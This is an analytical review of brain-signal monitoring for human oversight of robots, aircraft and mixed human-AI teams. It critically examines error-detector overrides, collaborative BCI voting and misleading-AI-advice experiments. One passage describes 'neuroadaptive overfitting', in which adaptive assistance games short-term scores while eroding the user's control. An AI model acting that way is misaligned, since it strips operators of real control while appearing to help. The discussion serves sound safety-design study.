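When there are only two options and the detector's error signal reverses the machine's choice, the detector improves accuracy only if it is right more often than the unaided machine. The one that supervised the Baxter robot was right 64% of the time, compared with 70% for the robot alone. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues set its threshold with a formula that gave misses more weight than false alarms, which makes sense if the signal only stops the robot. For a reversal, false alarms should have had more weight, because either mistake left the arm at the wrong object, and false alarms could occur in the 70%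 of trials where Baxter was right, while misses could occur only in the other 30%.

A stricter threshold would have avoided the harm but gained almost nothing. The detector's "area under the curve" was about 0.65 offline. This is the chance that a randomly picked error gets a higher score than a randomly picked correct choice, and guessing would give 0.5. If the scores for errors and for correct choices follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible threshold flags only about 5 trials in 100 and raises Baxter's accuracy from 70% to 70.6%.

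An override is less likely to help when there are more options. With three, switching at random away from a flagged error reaches the right target only half the time, so the required ratio of hits to false alarms is twice what it is with two.

### Why a stop can be worth thousands of false alarms

The formula above treats a missed error and a spoiled action as equally bad. A brief stop usually costs much less than the failure it might prevent. If a failure costs *C* and a needless stop costs *S*, stopping is worthwhile when

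$$e\,h\,C > (1-e)\,f\,S$$

Suppose a machine makes a catastrophic mistake once in 100,000 actions, and a detector catches 70% of these mistakes but also raises a false alarm on 5% of correct actions. In a million actions, the detector catches 7 of the 10 mistakes and raises about 50,000 false alarms. If an accident costs $10 million and a short stop costs $10, the stops prevent $70 million of damage for about $500,000, even though more than 99.9% of them are unnecessary.

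Reversal with the same detector could cause far more accidents than it prevents. If one needless reversal in 1,000 caused an equally serious accident, the override would cause 50 accidents while preventing 7. To break even, the override could cause such an accident in no more than about one in 7,000 needless reversals.

These numbers overstate the benefit of stopping, though. They are based on the assumption that stopping is safe, which is true of many robot arms but not of an aircraft on final approach or an instrument halfway through a cut. They also depend on the operator still reacting properly to a real alarm after some 7,000 false ones. Most people would have switched the system off long before then, so each additional false alarm does more harm than the last.

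### Errors that the operator does not notice

A hit rate measured in a laboratory usually describes people who are looking for errors and know what an error looks like. In practice, the operator has to notice the error first. Let *n* be the probability of that, and *d* the probability that the detector catches the response to a noticed error. If an unnoticed error looks to the detector like a correct action, the real hit rate is

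$$h = n\,d + (1-n)\,f$$

With *d* = 0.7, *f* = 0.3 and an operator who notices 60% of errors, *h* drops to 0.54. At a 30% error rate, where the override previously broke even, it now corrects about 16 errors per 100 actions but still spoils 21 correct actions.

Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, measured how much of the brain's response remains when a person misses an error. Sixteen volunteers steered a cursor with a joystick, and in half the trials the software turned the cursor's path by 3 to 12 degrees. After each trial, they reported whether they had seen a turn. They noticed 37% of the 3-degree turns and 79% of the 6-degree ones. The late, positive part of the ErrP averaged 0.47 microvolts for noticed 3-degree turns and 0.12 for missed ones. For 6-degree turns, the averages were 1.46 and 0.43.

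So a missed error produces only a weak brain response on average, perhaps because people half-noticed some of the turns they failed to report. The true gap between noticed and missed errors may be wider than the measured one, since some of the turns counted as noticed must have been lucky guesses. A decoder that is already unreliable on noticed errors has little signal to detect when the operator misses one. The volunteers were also moving the cursor themselves, so they were more likely to sense an error than someone who only watches.

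In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues found that people can become aware of an error without the early negative deflection, and that awareness is associated with the later positive one. An override that saves time by acting on the early deflection instead of waiting for the later one may therefore miss errors that the operator has consciously noticed.

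Evidence from people supervising an aircraft is scarcer. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the more realistic experiments, run by researchers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and several universities. Eighteen people watched a simulated aircraft avoid obstacles on a radar display. When an obstacle lay ahead, the system announced a turn to the left or right, and 40% of its choices led into another obstacle. The simulation then froze, and after a second the supervisor judged the choice right or wrong.

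The supervisors judged 97.6% of the choices correctly, but their brain activity differed only slightly between errors and correct choices. From about 530 to 610 milliseconds after the announcement, the response was weaker for errors. The researchers had predicted a stronger response, based on simpler laboratory tasks, but theta power rose more after errors, as they expected. A decoder that relies on the large late response seen in the simpler tasks could easily misread these supervisors' brain signals.

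We can't infer from this experiment how often a supervisor overlooks an error at work. People had unlimited time during the freeze, errors were common, and every choice required a verdict. The researchers also left the misjudged trials out of the EEG analysis. By the end of a session, the supervisors rated themselves much sleepier (6.0 compared with 3.7 on a nine-point scale) and their theta and alpha responses had weakened, but their accuracy held up. In a moving simulation with rare errors, the same sleepiness might well have made them miss some.

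An earlier and simpler experiment, *Human or not human?*, suggests that an operator's brain signals are difficult to decode when the operator is supervising a machine. One late component of the brain's response was weaker when people saw a machine make a mistake than when they saw a person make one. Responses to both human and machine errors were also weaker when the task was harder, which is when an operator would most need help.

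Training may help people notice errors. Liu and colleagues gave a second group of 16 people feedback from a live ErrP decoder, which showed whether its output matched what the cursor had done. After five days, this group detected 90% of the 6-degree turns, compared with 77% for the group that received ordinary feedback on its answers. At 3 degrees, the final difference (53% compared with 37%) fell just short of statistical significance. These scores count only trials with a turn, so they would also rise if people became more willing to report one. Still, a decoder too unreliable to control a machine might be useful for training the person who supervises it.

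### Brain signals against a button

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues imagined people supervising factory robots and instantly communicating "stop" without pushing a button, but their system took more than 800 milliseconds to reach a decision.

A manual response can be faster than a neural override. In *EEG & EMG dataset for the detection of errors*, Kueper, Chari and colleagues (2023) fitted eight people with a motorised elbow brace that briefly moved the wrong way in 6 of every 30 movements. The volunteers squeezed a ball in their other hand as soon as they felt an error, with a median response time of 720 milliseconds. They missed 9 of 480 errors and squeezed needlessly 5 times in roughly 1,920 correct movements.

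The volunteers' squeezes had a hit rate of 98.1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.26%, a ratio of about 377. By the break-even formula, a machine that reversed its action at every squeeze would benefit even if it erred only once in 370 actions. None of the EEG decoders in the robot experiments came close to this. The volunteers expected errors and felt them in their own arm, so a bored supervisor watching a screen would do worse, but boredom would also weaken the supervisor's brain response.

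Braking is a more promising case for the brain signal, because moving a foot between pedals takes time. In a driving simulator, 18 people followed a car at 100 km/h and had to brake hard when it did. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, report that a detector using EEG and leg-muscle signals along with the pedals could have saved around 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres of braking distance. A later experiment with 20 people in a real car on a test track confirmed that these signals revealed braking early. Part of this early detection comes from the muscle sensors, which pick up the leg tensing as the movement starts.

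Nguyen and Chung (2019) reported a much larger time saving in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*. They detected emergency braking about 600 milliseconds before it happened, with 91% accuracy, in ten people. But drivers in such experiments brake quickly. *EEG-based emergency braking intention detection during simulated driving* gives an average reaction time of 763 milliseconds and cites earlier figures from 665 to 834. If Nguyen and Chung's drivers were similar, their detector responded only about 65 to 235 milliseconds after the emergency began. That is very early for a decision to brake, so the detector may have picked up the driver's response to seeing the hazard, and a forward-facing radar can detect a braking car without using brain signals.

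A car that brakes at the first neural sign of intention also takes away the driver's last chance to change their mind. Blankertz and colleagues point out that brain activity that prepares a movement doesn't always reflect the final decision. A driver may start to brake and then see that steering around the obstacle is better.

### Asking first, and waiting for a steady signal

The obvious safeguard is to pause the machine and have the operator confirm whether the action was wrong, so that a false alarm leads to a question instead of a reversal. This works less well when false alarms are common. In the earlier example of a machine with a 1% error rate and a detector with *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3, the operator would be asked 304 questions in 1,000 actions, only 7 of them about real errors. An operator who answered 97.6% of them correctly, the accuracy of the ONERA supervisors, would correct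 6.8 errors and mistakenly reverse 7.1 good actions. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the operator would face 37 questions and mistakenly reverse fewer than one good action.

The designer can instead let the operator cancel an action without being prompted. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 people directed robots in a simulated kitchen using their gaze and EEG signals from imagined movements. They could clench their jaw to cancel a chosen action at any time before it started. Muscle sensors detected the clench, so the safeguard did not depend on the noisy EEG it was there to correct.

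Another approach is to act only if the signal persists. Suppose the detector has to flag three windows in a row, and its mistakes in each are independent. The false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 2.7% and the hit rate from 70% to 34%, so the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate rises from 2.3 to 12.7. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because windows overlap and a tense jaw can contaminate all three. The method also works only for states that last, so it would miss an ErrP, which is over in less than a second.

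Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *NeuroCommitSSM*, a system that decides when an assistive robot arm may start to move. It checks the user's intentions rather than the machine's errors, but false alarms are a problem for it too. They recorded EEG, arm-muscle activity and eye movements from 32 healthy people doing everyday tasks such as picking up a clock or switching on a fan. Four times a second, the software estimates how ready the person is to act. It allows the arm to start only if this score stays above a threshold for several time windows in a row. Cameras and planning software must also confirm that the target is visible and the arm can reach it without a collision.

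In tests on people absent from its training data, the system produced 0.75 false starts per 1,000 windows of rest, or about 11 an hour at four windows a second. The closest rival design produced 6.5 per 1,000 windows. However, much of the system's apparent safety came from allowing fewer starts overall. It allowed one in only about 30% of trials, compared with about 85% for the rival.

The EEG contributed little. The system distinguished action from rest with 95.0% accuracy using all its sensors, 94.3% without the EEG, and 78.5% with the EEG alone. False starts rose from 0.75 to 1.23 per 1,000 windows without the EEG, but the results varied so much between people that this difference means little. The muscle sensors did well because the volunteers were moving their arms, which many people who need such a robot can't do.

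Sultan and colleagues then replayed 42 recorded trials through a real robot arm, using four sets of rules:

| Rule for starting | False starts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained readiness signal only | 11.9% | 40.5% |
| Target check only | 100% | 42.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Both, with the robot helping to make the action feasible | 2.4% | 97.6% |

The conditions in the first and last rows used the same biological signals, so the improvement came from the robot's knowledge of its surroundings. False starts fell from five trials to one. The success rate is puzzling given the earlier result, because the arm must have received permission to start in at least 41 of the 42 trials, compared with about 30% in the main test. The replayed trials came from two other people, whose signals may have been unusually easy to read. Because their signals were recorded, they could not react to what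 the arm did.

### Checking the signal and limiting the action

A system can also refuse to act on a recording that looks unreliable. GUARDIAN, which Kim and Parker Jones (2025) describe in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, makes three checks of this kind before a robot carries out a decoded command:

- The decoder must not spread its probabilities too evenly over the possible commands.
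- Power between 20 and 45 hertz, where muscle activity shows up, must not be far above the person's normal level.
- The decoder's favourite command must not have changed too often over the last ten estimates.

The software then turns the command into a plan and checks that the object is within reach, the robot's position is safe and the next step is possible. If any check fails, the robot halts.

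Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN on public recordings of nine people who imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue, with each movement standing for a robot command. The four decoders identified the movement correctly in only 27% to 46% of trials, and guessing would give 25%. GUARDIAN still achieved a "safety rate" of 94% to 97%, which is the share of trials in which it halted a wrong command or let a right one through, but it did so by halting 52% to 71% of all commands. A user would find such a robot frustrating, though frequent halts are the right response to decoders this poor. As one decoder's accuracy declined within a session, GUARDIAN went from halting 49% of its commands to halting 58%.

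The safety rate is hard to believe, because GUARDIAN would have to identify almost every time whether a decoder close to guessing was right. The decoders' confidence could hardly have helped, since the weakest decoder was right 23% of the time when it was about 85% confident and 25% of the time when it was about 35% confident. In a separate test, halting on low confidence alone gave safety rates of only 57% to 70%, with 68% to 87% of commands halted. The paper also reports a safety rate of 36.5% for clean signals in its noise experiment, which conflicts with the main result. GUARDIAN's list of checks is a sensible design, but these numbers don't establish how well it works.

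The reported delay of under a millisecond covers only the computation and excludes the seconds of EEG that the decoders need first.

Formal limits on the robot's actions are more reliable because they don't require the software to infer what a person wants. Douglas and colleagues used a mathematical constraint, called a control barrier function, that adjusts any movement that would take the arm outside safe bounds. Their system also ignored impossible commands, such as placing a pot that the robot had not yet picked up. These limits reduce the harm from a false alarm, whatever its cause, but they don't prevent an action that is permitted but wrong, such as a smooth, collision-free turn towards the wrong runway.

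### When the system adapts to the operator

The calculations so far treat *h*, *f* and *n* as fixed. In a system that keeps learning, they change as the software and the operator adjust to each other. Nagarajan (2026) argues in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* that this mutual adjustment can raise a system's scores while weakening the user's control, and calls the result neuroadaptive overfitting.

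Such systems can easily measure lower workload, smoother movement and quick acceptance of the machine's actions. If the software adapts to improve these scores, it may drift away from what the user wants over the long run, such as staying in control or getting better at the task. Nagarajan defines overfitting as a change in assistance, made in response to the user, that raises a short-term score but worsens performance on a longer-term goal the designers specified in advance. A fixed system that always helps too much is therefore a case of over-assistance only. Overfitting also differs from automation bias, which concerns how a person responds to a machine, because the main fault is in how the machine has learned to help.

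Nagarajan's examples are communication devices, robotic limbs, rehabilitation and brain stimulation, but the argument also applies to an override. Suppose the software learns from how often the operator contests its reversals. The operator contests every bad one at first but gives up after a few hundred false alarms, so the software records fewer objections and reverses more readily. Measured acceptance rises and measured workload falls, but the operator has lost control of the machine. Similarly, an adaptive cockpit rewarded for keeping an EEG workload index low could take over more and more tasks until the pilot is out of practice.

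Nagarajan's remedy is to vary the pace of assistance. The system acts at once when the evidence is clear and little is at stake, offers alternatives or a quick confirmation when it is less sure, and asks explicitly, abstains or returns control when an error could be serious. This last rule is a problem in aviation, where the most serious errors often leave the least time for a question, and returning control to an operator who is out of the loop may be the worst choice available. A designer would have to make the system account for the time remaining, and settle beforehand which actions it may take without asking.

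Nagarajan presents no experiment, so it remains unknown how often neuroadaptive overfitting happens or whether pacing prevents it. To study this, the paper recommends keeping the decoded brain signals the same and varying only the assistance, so that researchers can't mistake a better decoder for a better policy. It also recommends reducing the assistance at the end to see how well people manage. To test an override this way, researchers would switch it off after some weeks and count how many of the machine's errors the operator still catches by hand, compared with an operator who had only ever had a stop button.

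## Combining neural confidence with human and AI judgements

Brain signals can also adjust how much each person's answer counts in a group decision. Systems that do this are called collaborative brain-computer interfaces. In the most common design, each person answers by pressing a button, and answers with higher neural confidence get more weight.

The 2019 review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes other ways to pool brain data, such as averaging the whole group's raw EEG or feeding everyone's features into one classifier. Several studies found that it often works best to use a separate classifier for each person and combine the outputs by vote, especially if the vote uses the classifiers' scores and not just their final decisions.

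### When voting helps

Suppose three people each answer correctly with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right if at least two of them are right, which has probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Majority voting amplifies voters' tendency to be right or wrong. If three people judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If each is right only 43.5% of the time, as the drone operators were when the AI misled them, the majority is right only 40.3% of the time.

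Weighted voting lets a confident minority win. Let $d_i$ be +1 if person *i* answers "target" and −1 if the answer is "non-target". The group chooses "target" if

$$\sum_i w_i d_i > 0$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of that person's vote. If errors are independent and each person's probability of being right, $p_i$, is known, the best weight is $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. Someone who is 90% likely to be right gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is 60% likely gets 0.4. One person at 90% should therefore outvote two at 60%, and would be right in four out of five such disagreements (if targets and non-targets are equally common).

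Both kinds of voting are much less accurate when people make the same mistakes. Across the dim-light trials in the drone experiment, the average operator was right about 84% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of eight such operators would be right 98.6% of the time. The simulated teams of eight were right just under 90% of the time, partly because each wrong label misled many operators at once. Neural confidence can correct these shared errors only if the wrong label affects the brain signal less than it affects the button press.

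### The Essex experiments

Much of the work on neural confidence comes from Riccardo Poli's group at the University of Essex. In *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, Poli, Valeriani and Cinel (2014) briefly showed ten people two sets of three shapes and asked whether the sets were identical. The volunteers worked alone on the same 224 trials, and the researchers later combined the answers of every possible group of volunteers.

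For each person, they trained a model to predict wrong answers from EEG recorded between one second before the button press and half a second after it. They tested each model only on trials left out of its training, and used an exponential function to convert its output into a weight. The median weight was 27.0 for correct answers and 21.9 for wrong ones, so a typical correct answer counted for about 1.2 times as much as a typical wrong one. The team also built weights from response times alone, because people usually answer faster when they are sure.

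The average person made errors in 12.5% of trials. Groups had these error rates:

| Group size | Simple majority | Weighted by response time | Weighted by EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.23% | 7.16% | 7.36% |
| 7 | 4.31% | 4.25% | 4.13% |
| 8 | 4.31% | 3.92% | 3.67% |
| 9 | 3.79% | 3.92% | 3.52% |
| 10 | 3.79% | 3.12% | 2.67% |

EEG weighting helped mainly by breaking ties. Under simple majority voting, adding an eighth person to a group of seven doesn't improve accuracy, because the extra vote can change the result only by creating a tie, which the researchers scored as a coin toss. In groups of eight, EEG weighting cut the error rate by 0.64 percentage points, or between one and two trials out of 224. In groups of seven, where ties can't happen, it cut the rate by 0.18 points. Weighting votes by response time alone, which doesn't require an EEG cap, achieved about 60% of the improvement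 in groups of eight.

Even with no AI to mislead them, the volunteers often made the same mistakes, because some pairs of shapes were hard for almost everyone. If seven people each had an error rate of 12.5% and made their errors independently, the majority would be wrong in about 0.6% of trials. The actual figure was 4.31%.

Poli and colleagues also sped up decisions in large groups without using EEG, by counting only the three fastest answers in each group of nine. The error rate was 4.4% and the decision took 610 milliseconds. Waiting for all nine answers took 1,550 milliseconds and reduced the error rate only to 3.79%.

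Participants in the 2014 experiment did not rate their confidence, but those in later experiments did. Davide Valeriani and Poli summarise two of these in *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*. In a search through cluttered scenes, the software's score predicted correct answers better than people's own ratings. In a search for a face in a crowd, groups weighted by the software's score were more accurate than groups weighted by stated confidence. The software used response times as well as EEG, so these gains cannot be attributed to EEG alone.

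### An AI as another voter

Valeriani and Poli then added a face-recognition network to the group. Ten volunteers saw each image of a crowd for 300 milliseconds and decided whether a particular person was in it. That person appeared in a quarter of the images. The network judged the same images separately, and the volunteers never saw its answers.

The network was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the average volunteer, but it found only 41.7% of the targets, while the average volunteer found 56.9%. The network was more accurate overall because it almost never raised a false alarm. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how useful a searcher is, since a program that always answered "absent" would have scored 75%.

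A person and the network gave different answers in 28.9% of trials on average, about as often as two people did (30.7%), so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Adding the network's vote to those of two people raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and even the largest groups gained 2 or 3 points.

For groups of two to six people, adding the network as a second kind of observer helped more than weighting the votes by EEG. The two methods did about equally well in groups of seven, and EEG weighting did better in groups of eight and nine. Using both worked best in groups of three to nine.

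Groups did not get much better at finding targets as they grew larger. In 39% of the images that contained the target face, most of the volunteers missed it. Confidence weights can correct the group's answer on such an image only if the few people who saw the face are much more confident than everyone else.

The network improved these groups' decisions partly because nobody saw its answer before voting. The drone operators saw the AI's label before they answered, so its errors influenced their votes. To benefit from both human and AI judgement, a designer can collect the human answers first and then count the AI as another voter.

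### From laboratory groups to mixed teams

A group that waits for its slowest member may decide too late. In *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021) developed a system that can give an answer at any time after the first vote and becomes more accurate as more votes and data arrive. They tested it in two scenarios of military relevance and reported that it increased both speed and accuracy.

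The Essex group also leads the British side of a UK-US project, described in the University of Essex's *Building trust in human-machine teams through brain-computer-interface augmentation*. Maryam Shanechi of the University of Southern California leads the American side, and the other partners include Oxford, Berkeley and Harvard Medical School. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense and the UK Ministry of Defence jointly fund the project.

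The project aims to build AI team members that learn and decide as well as people do, a brain-computer interface that estimates people's confidence, and another AI system that coordinates the team and combines its decisions. The planned prototype would help with strategic problems such as distributing aid after a hurricane. In the Essex experiments, which used much simpler tasks such as matching shapes, researchers could train the software on thousands of answers known to be right or wrong. Nobody can score a decision about which town to help first in the same way.

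In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues (2025) varied the personality of AI teammates in two experiments. People trusted a "humanized" AI more, but in the preliminary data this did not necessarily improve performance.

### Misleading advice in the drone task

The drone experiment by Baker and colleagues tests the strongest argument for using neural confidence in a team. If an AI misleads the whole team, votes and stated confidence may both become unreliable, but the members' brain signals may still reflect what they saw.

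Each of the 17 operators judged about 150 objects in dim light by pressing a button, then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each operator on the EEG from the first 0.8 seconds after the coloured aiming mark appeared. They then grouped the recordings into every possible team of two, four, six and eight. In "brain-only" teams, the classifiers' outputs replaced the button presses as votes.

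The paper appeared in November 2025, and the researchers revised it in December. The revision changed the main result drastically. These are the scores for teams of eight in dim light when the AI was wrong:

| | November version | December version |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Weighted by stated confidence | 51.1% | 54.4% |
| Brain signal alone | 98.4% | 68.3% |
| Average individual | 84.4% | 43.5% |
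| Best individual in the team | 92.2% | 82.6% |

The individual scores in the November version cannot be right. It reports that the average individual scored 84.4% when the AI was wrong, but two-person majorities scored only 44.4% on those trials, and a two-person majority that breaks ties with a coin toss is exactly as accurate as its average member. The 84.4% is almost identical to the average over all dim-light trials, so the researchers probably forgot to restrict it to the trials where the AI was wrong. The revised figure of 43.5% fits the team results much better.

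The revision also reverses one of the paper's boldest claims, that the brain-only team outperformed its best member. The team was 6 percentage points ahead in the November version but is 14 points behind in the revised results. Some people therefore did far better than the brain-only team without any decoding, although a real team could not easily take advantage of this because it would not know beforehand which member would best resist bad advice.

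Brain data still helped when the AI was wrong. The revised brain-only score is 14 points above the score for stated confidence and 26 points above the majority's. Across all the dim-light trials, including those where the AI was right, adding brain data to stated confidence raised the accuracy of eight-person teams from 91.1% to 93.3%, or about three more correct trials in 150.

### How often the AI must be wrong

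Brain-only voting helps when the AI is wrong but does slightly worse than a majority vote when the AI is right. Whether it helps overall depends on how often the AI errs, which we can work out from the averages in the revised paper. A majority of eight was right 99.00% of the time when the AI was right, 42.65% when it was wrong and 89.35% overall. If the AI was wrong in a share *e* of trials, then

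$$99.00(1-e) + 42.65e = 89.35$$

and therefore

$$e = \frac{99.00 - 89.35}{99.00 - 42.65} \approx 17.1\%$$

The November figures provide a check, because the AI's implied error rate should be the same for both voting methods. The results from majority voting and from teams that combined stated confidence with brain data both imply a rate of 17.6%.

The same method implies that brain-only teams in the revised paper were right about 96.1% of the time when the AI was right. They match majority voting when

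$$99.00 - 56.35e = 96.1 - 27.8e$$

which gives *e* ≈ 10%. At the experiment's error rate of 17.1%, brain-only voting scores about 91.3% and majority voting 89.4%. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of trials, majority voting would win by 96.2% to 94.7%.

Weighting votes by stated confidence is harder to beat. The revised averages imply that teams using this method were right about 98.7% of the time when the AI was right. Brain-only voting is then more accurate only if the AI is wrong in more than about 16% of trials, and in the experiment it was wrong slightly more often than that. Overall, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 91.3% for brain-only voting and 91.1% for stated confidence, but brain-only voting requires EEG caps.

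These thresholds are valid only if people react to wrong advice the same way however often it occurs. Operators would probably trust a more accurate AI more, and so be more likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. That would lower the thresholds, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

Combining brain data with confidence ratings makes more sense than choosing between them. The combined method scored 93.3%, which suggests that the brain data contained some information the ratings did not.

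### Fast and slow advice

The May 2026 follow-up by Baker and colleagues kept the scene dark and changed the AI assistant. The fast assistant coloured the aiming mark at once, and the slow one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds. When the assistant was wrong, the results were:

| | Fast assistant | Slow assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed accuracy of the assistant | 78% | 90% |
| Average operator | 50.2% | 61.1% |
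| One operator's brain signal alone | 70.1% | 75.8% |
| Team of eight, weighted by response speed | 74.2% | 100% |

With the fast assistant, adding brain data raised the score of eight-person teams from 74.2% to 81.8%. With the slow assistant, eight-person teams had no room to improve, but the score of four-person teams rose from 85.9% to 92.8%.

A team of eight therefore gained 26 points with the slower assistant, compared with 8 points from the brain data. As with the individual scores, the delay may not explain the whole gain. The slower assistant's greater accuracy might have made its rare errors more persuasive, or it might have made those errors on easier objects. Testing the same assistant with and without a delay would separate these effects.

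The perfect score is surprising, because on average six or seven of the 17 operators were wrong in each of these trials. In some teams of eight, most members would then be wrong, and a simple majority vote would fail. Weighting votes by speed may explain the score, because it gave the most weight to operators who answered in under 0.9 seconds, before they had seen the advice.

Baker and colleagues instead argue that fast advice causes "blind compliance" and slow advice causes "cognitive conflict", and that their software adapted to capture each. But the EEG they analysed ended 0.8 seconds after the aiming mark appeared, before the slow advice arrived, so it could not contain a reaction to that advice. The software did accept trials with slower button presses in the slow condition, but this changed which trials it used and did not extend the EEG.

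A simpler explanation is that the EEG in the slow condition reflected the operator's own view of the object, uninfluenced by the AI. The EEG would then be useful, but the operator could record the same view directly by pressing a button before the advice appears. The experiment did not compare the two methods.

The follow-up also used a fairly weak baseline. It reported gains over teams whose judgements were weighted by response speed, although the operators had rated their confidence too. In the first experiment, weighting by stated confidence did better than a simple majority, so it might have accounted for some of the improvement credited to the brain data.

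### Seventeen people and millions of teams

In both papers, Baker and colleagues report more than 11 million simulated team decisions. But the teams were drawn from only 17 people, who can form 24,310 different teams of eight. Two of those teams share almost four members on average, and all the teams judged the same objects.

If the AI was wrong in about 17% of roughly 150 trials, the main result of the first paper is based on about 26 objects and 440 individual answers. In the follow-up, the slow assistant would have been wrong about 15 times, so the perfect score is based on about 15 objects. Simulating every team gives a precise average for these people and objects, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change with other people or objects.

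The statistical tests in the papers do not account for this. The November version gives a *t* value of 598.75 for the difference between brain-only and majority voting, as if each simulated decision were new evidence. In the follow-up, the researchers reply that the number of decisions gives "a high degree of statistical confidence". They also argue that matched tests are appropriate because every method is applied to the same teams and trials. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it does not increase the number of people tested. The researchers could have repeatedly left out some people and some objects and checked whether the difference remained.

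They also defend the sample of 17 as normal for this field and large enough to compare conditions within the same person. That is reasonable for large differences, such as the effect of wrong advice on the average operator, but less convincing for gains of a few points between voting methods.

The follow-up may not have tested new people, so it should not count as a replication in a second group. Both papers report 20 recruits and three exclusions, leaving 17 participants, ten of them women, with an average age of 24.2 and a standard deviation of 5.04. Either the same people took part in both experiments, or the follow-up reused the first paper's description of its participants. The second explanation has some support, because the follow-up also describes alternating blocks of low and high workload, even though it states elsewhere that the scene was always dark.

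In the first paper, the classifiers may also have been scored on trials they had learned from. The researchers chose each classifier's features and settings using a balanced part of a person's data, then applied the finished classifier to all of that person's valid trials. If those included the training trials, the scores are too high. In the follow-up, they state that the team simulations used only predictions for trials held out from training, which resolves this problem if the rest of the procedure was equally strict. However, the software also searched for the part of the session and the range of response times in which the two classes were easiest to separate. If that search used the test trials, the results would still be inflated.

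The first paper also leaves unclear what its classifiers predicted. The methods section describes a classifier that labels the operator's decision "correct" or "incorrect", but the voting rules treat its output as "target" or "non-target". One could convert the labels by keeping the operator's answer when it is labelled "correct" and reversing it when it is labelled "incorrect". But the vote would then still depend on the button press, so the team would not be what the researchers call "neuro-decoupled". If the simulation instead counted every "correct" label as a right answer, a classifier that usually output "correct" would score well even when everyone had been fooled.

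The November version's own test of neural confidence adds to the doubt. The classifier's confidence score had almost no correlation with whether the operator was right (*r* = 0.017), while stated confidence had a weak one (*r* = 0.194). Baker and colleagues interpret the gap as proof that the brain signal was free of the AI's influence. But a score unrelated to correctness would normally be a poor weight. They reply that the classifier's predictions can be accurate even if the score has no simple linear relationship with correctness. This is possible, but then the predictions are useful and the confidence score is not. The test also appears to cover the wrong trials. The reported *p*-value of 0.380 implies about 2,700 answers, close to the total for all dim-light trials and about six times the number in which the AI was wrong.

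All the teams were simulated, so no member saw a colleague's answer or learned what the software decided. In the follow-up, the researchers argue that this is realistic for remote operations, where people often contribute to a joint result without meeting. That is a fair point about operators who never communicate, but even they would notice if the system kept overruling them, and they might then answer less carefully.

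### A test on unfamiliar people

In September 2026, Baker, Hinton and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses in *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality*. They recorded EEG from 23 people in a similar drone task, stated clearly that their covariance-based classifier predicted whether a decision was correct, and tested it on people who were not in its training data. They analysed only human judgement and did not test misleading AI advice.

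In dim light, people were right 77.6% of the time, and the classifier correctly judged whether they were right 61.4% of the time. The researchers found this significantly better than a chance level of 50%, but a program that always answered "correct" would have scored 77.6%. The classifier flagged 46.3% of wrong decisions and 35.2% of right ones, a ratio of 1.3. By the break-even formula for overrides, reversing every flagged decision would improve accuracy only if the ratio were above 3.5.

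A weak signal can still be useful for breaking ties. When a simulated team split evenly in dim light, weighting the votes by EEG gave the right answer 57.2% of the time for pairs and 88.2% for teams of 16. It couldn't help much outside ties, since a simple majority of 16 was already right in 94–99% of all trials.

In daylight, the same EEG weighting reduced the accuracy of eight-person teams on tied votes to about 10%, far worse than tossing a coin. People made so few errors that the classifier had few examples to learn from, and it recognised only 12.3% of those errors. Both results for large teams need caution because a team of 16 contains most of the 23 participants. Nearly every simulated team therefore resolves a given tie the same way, and a few unusual objects can push the score towards either extreme.

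Stated confidence was better than EEG at resolving ties in both conditions, with 99.4% resolved correctly for teams of 16 in dim light and 94.3% for teams of eight in daylight. This contradicts the earlier Essex finding that software scores were better than people's own ratings. The Essex software used response times as well as EEG, and its EEG included the half-second after the button press, when the brain may respond to a mistake. The drone study used only EEG from before the press.

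Baker and colleagues conclude that neural weighting should be used only under high workload. A system that followed this advice would need to detect high workload, and using a second EEG classifier to do so would add more errors. In this experiment, a light meter would have been enough to identify the high-workload conditions.

They also argue that the brain signal has an advantage over confidence ratings because it is available before the person has finished deciding. The experiment supports this only in part. The EEG window ended 100 milliseconds before each button press, and in live use the time of the press would not be known in advance. The team must also still wait for the press, because the signal only weights the person's vote. The time saved is the second or two it takes to rate one's confidence, which could matter in an emergency but seldom would in a surveillance task where each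 object stays in view for longer.

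## Surgery: measuring the surgeon's mental load and acting on it

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and moves hand controls, and the robot copies the movements with instruments inside the body. The widely used da Vinci robot makes no surgical decisions of its own, as Agarwal, Ang and Wong (2026) note in their review *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, so a detector of error-related potentials would have few machine errors to correct. Most surgical researchers use brain signals to estimate workload, so that the robot, other equipment or colleagues can help when the surgeon is overloaded.

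### What a brain signal could change in the operating theatre

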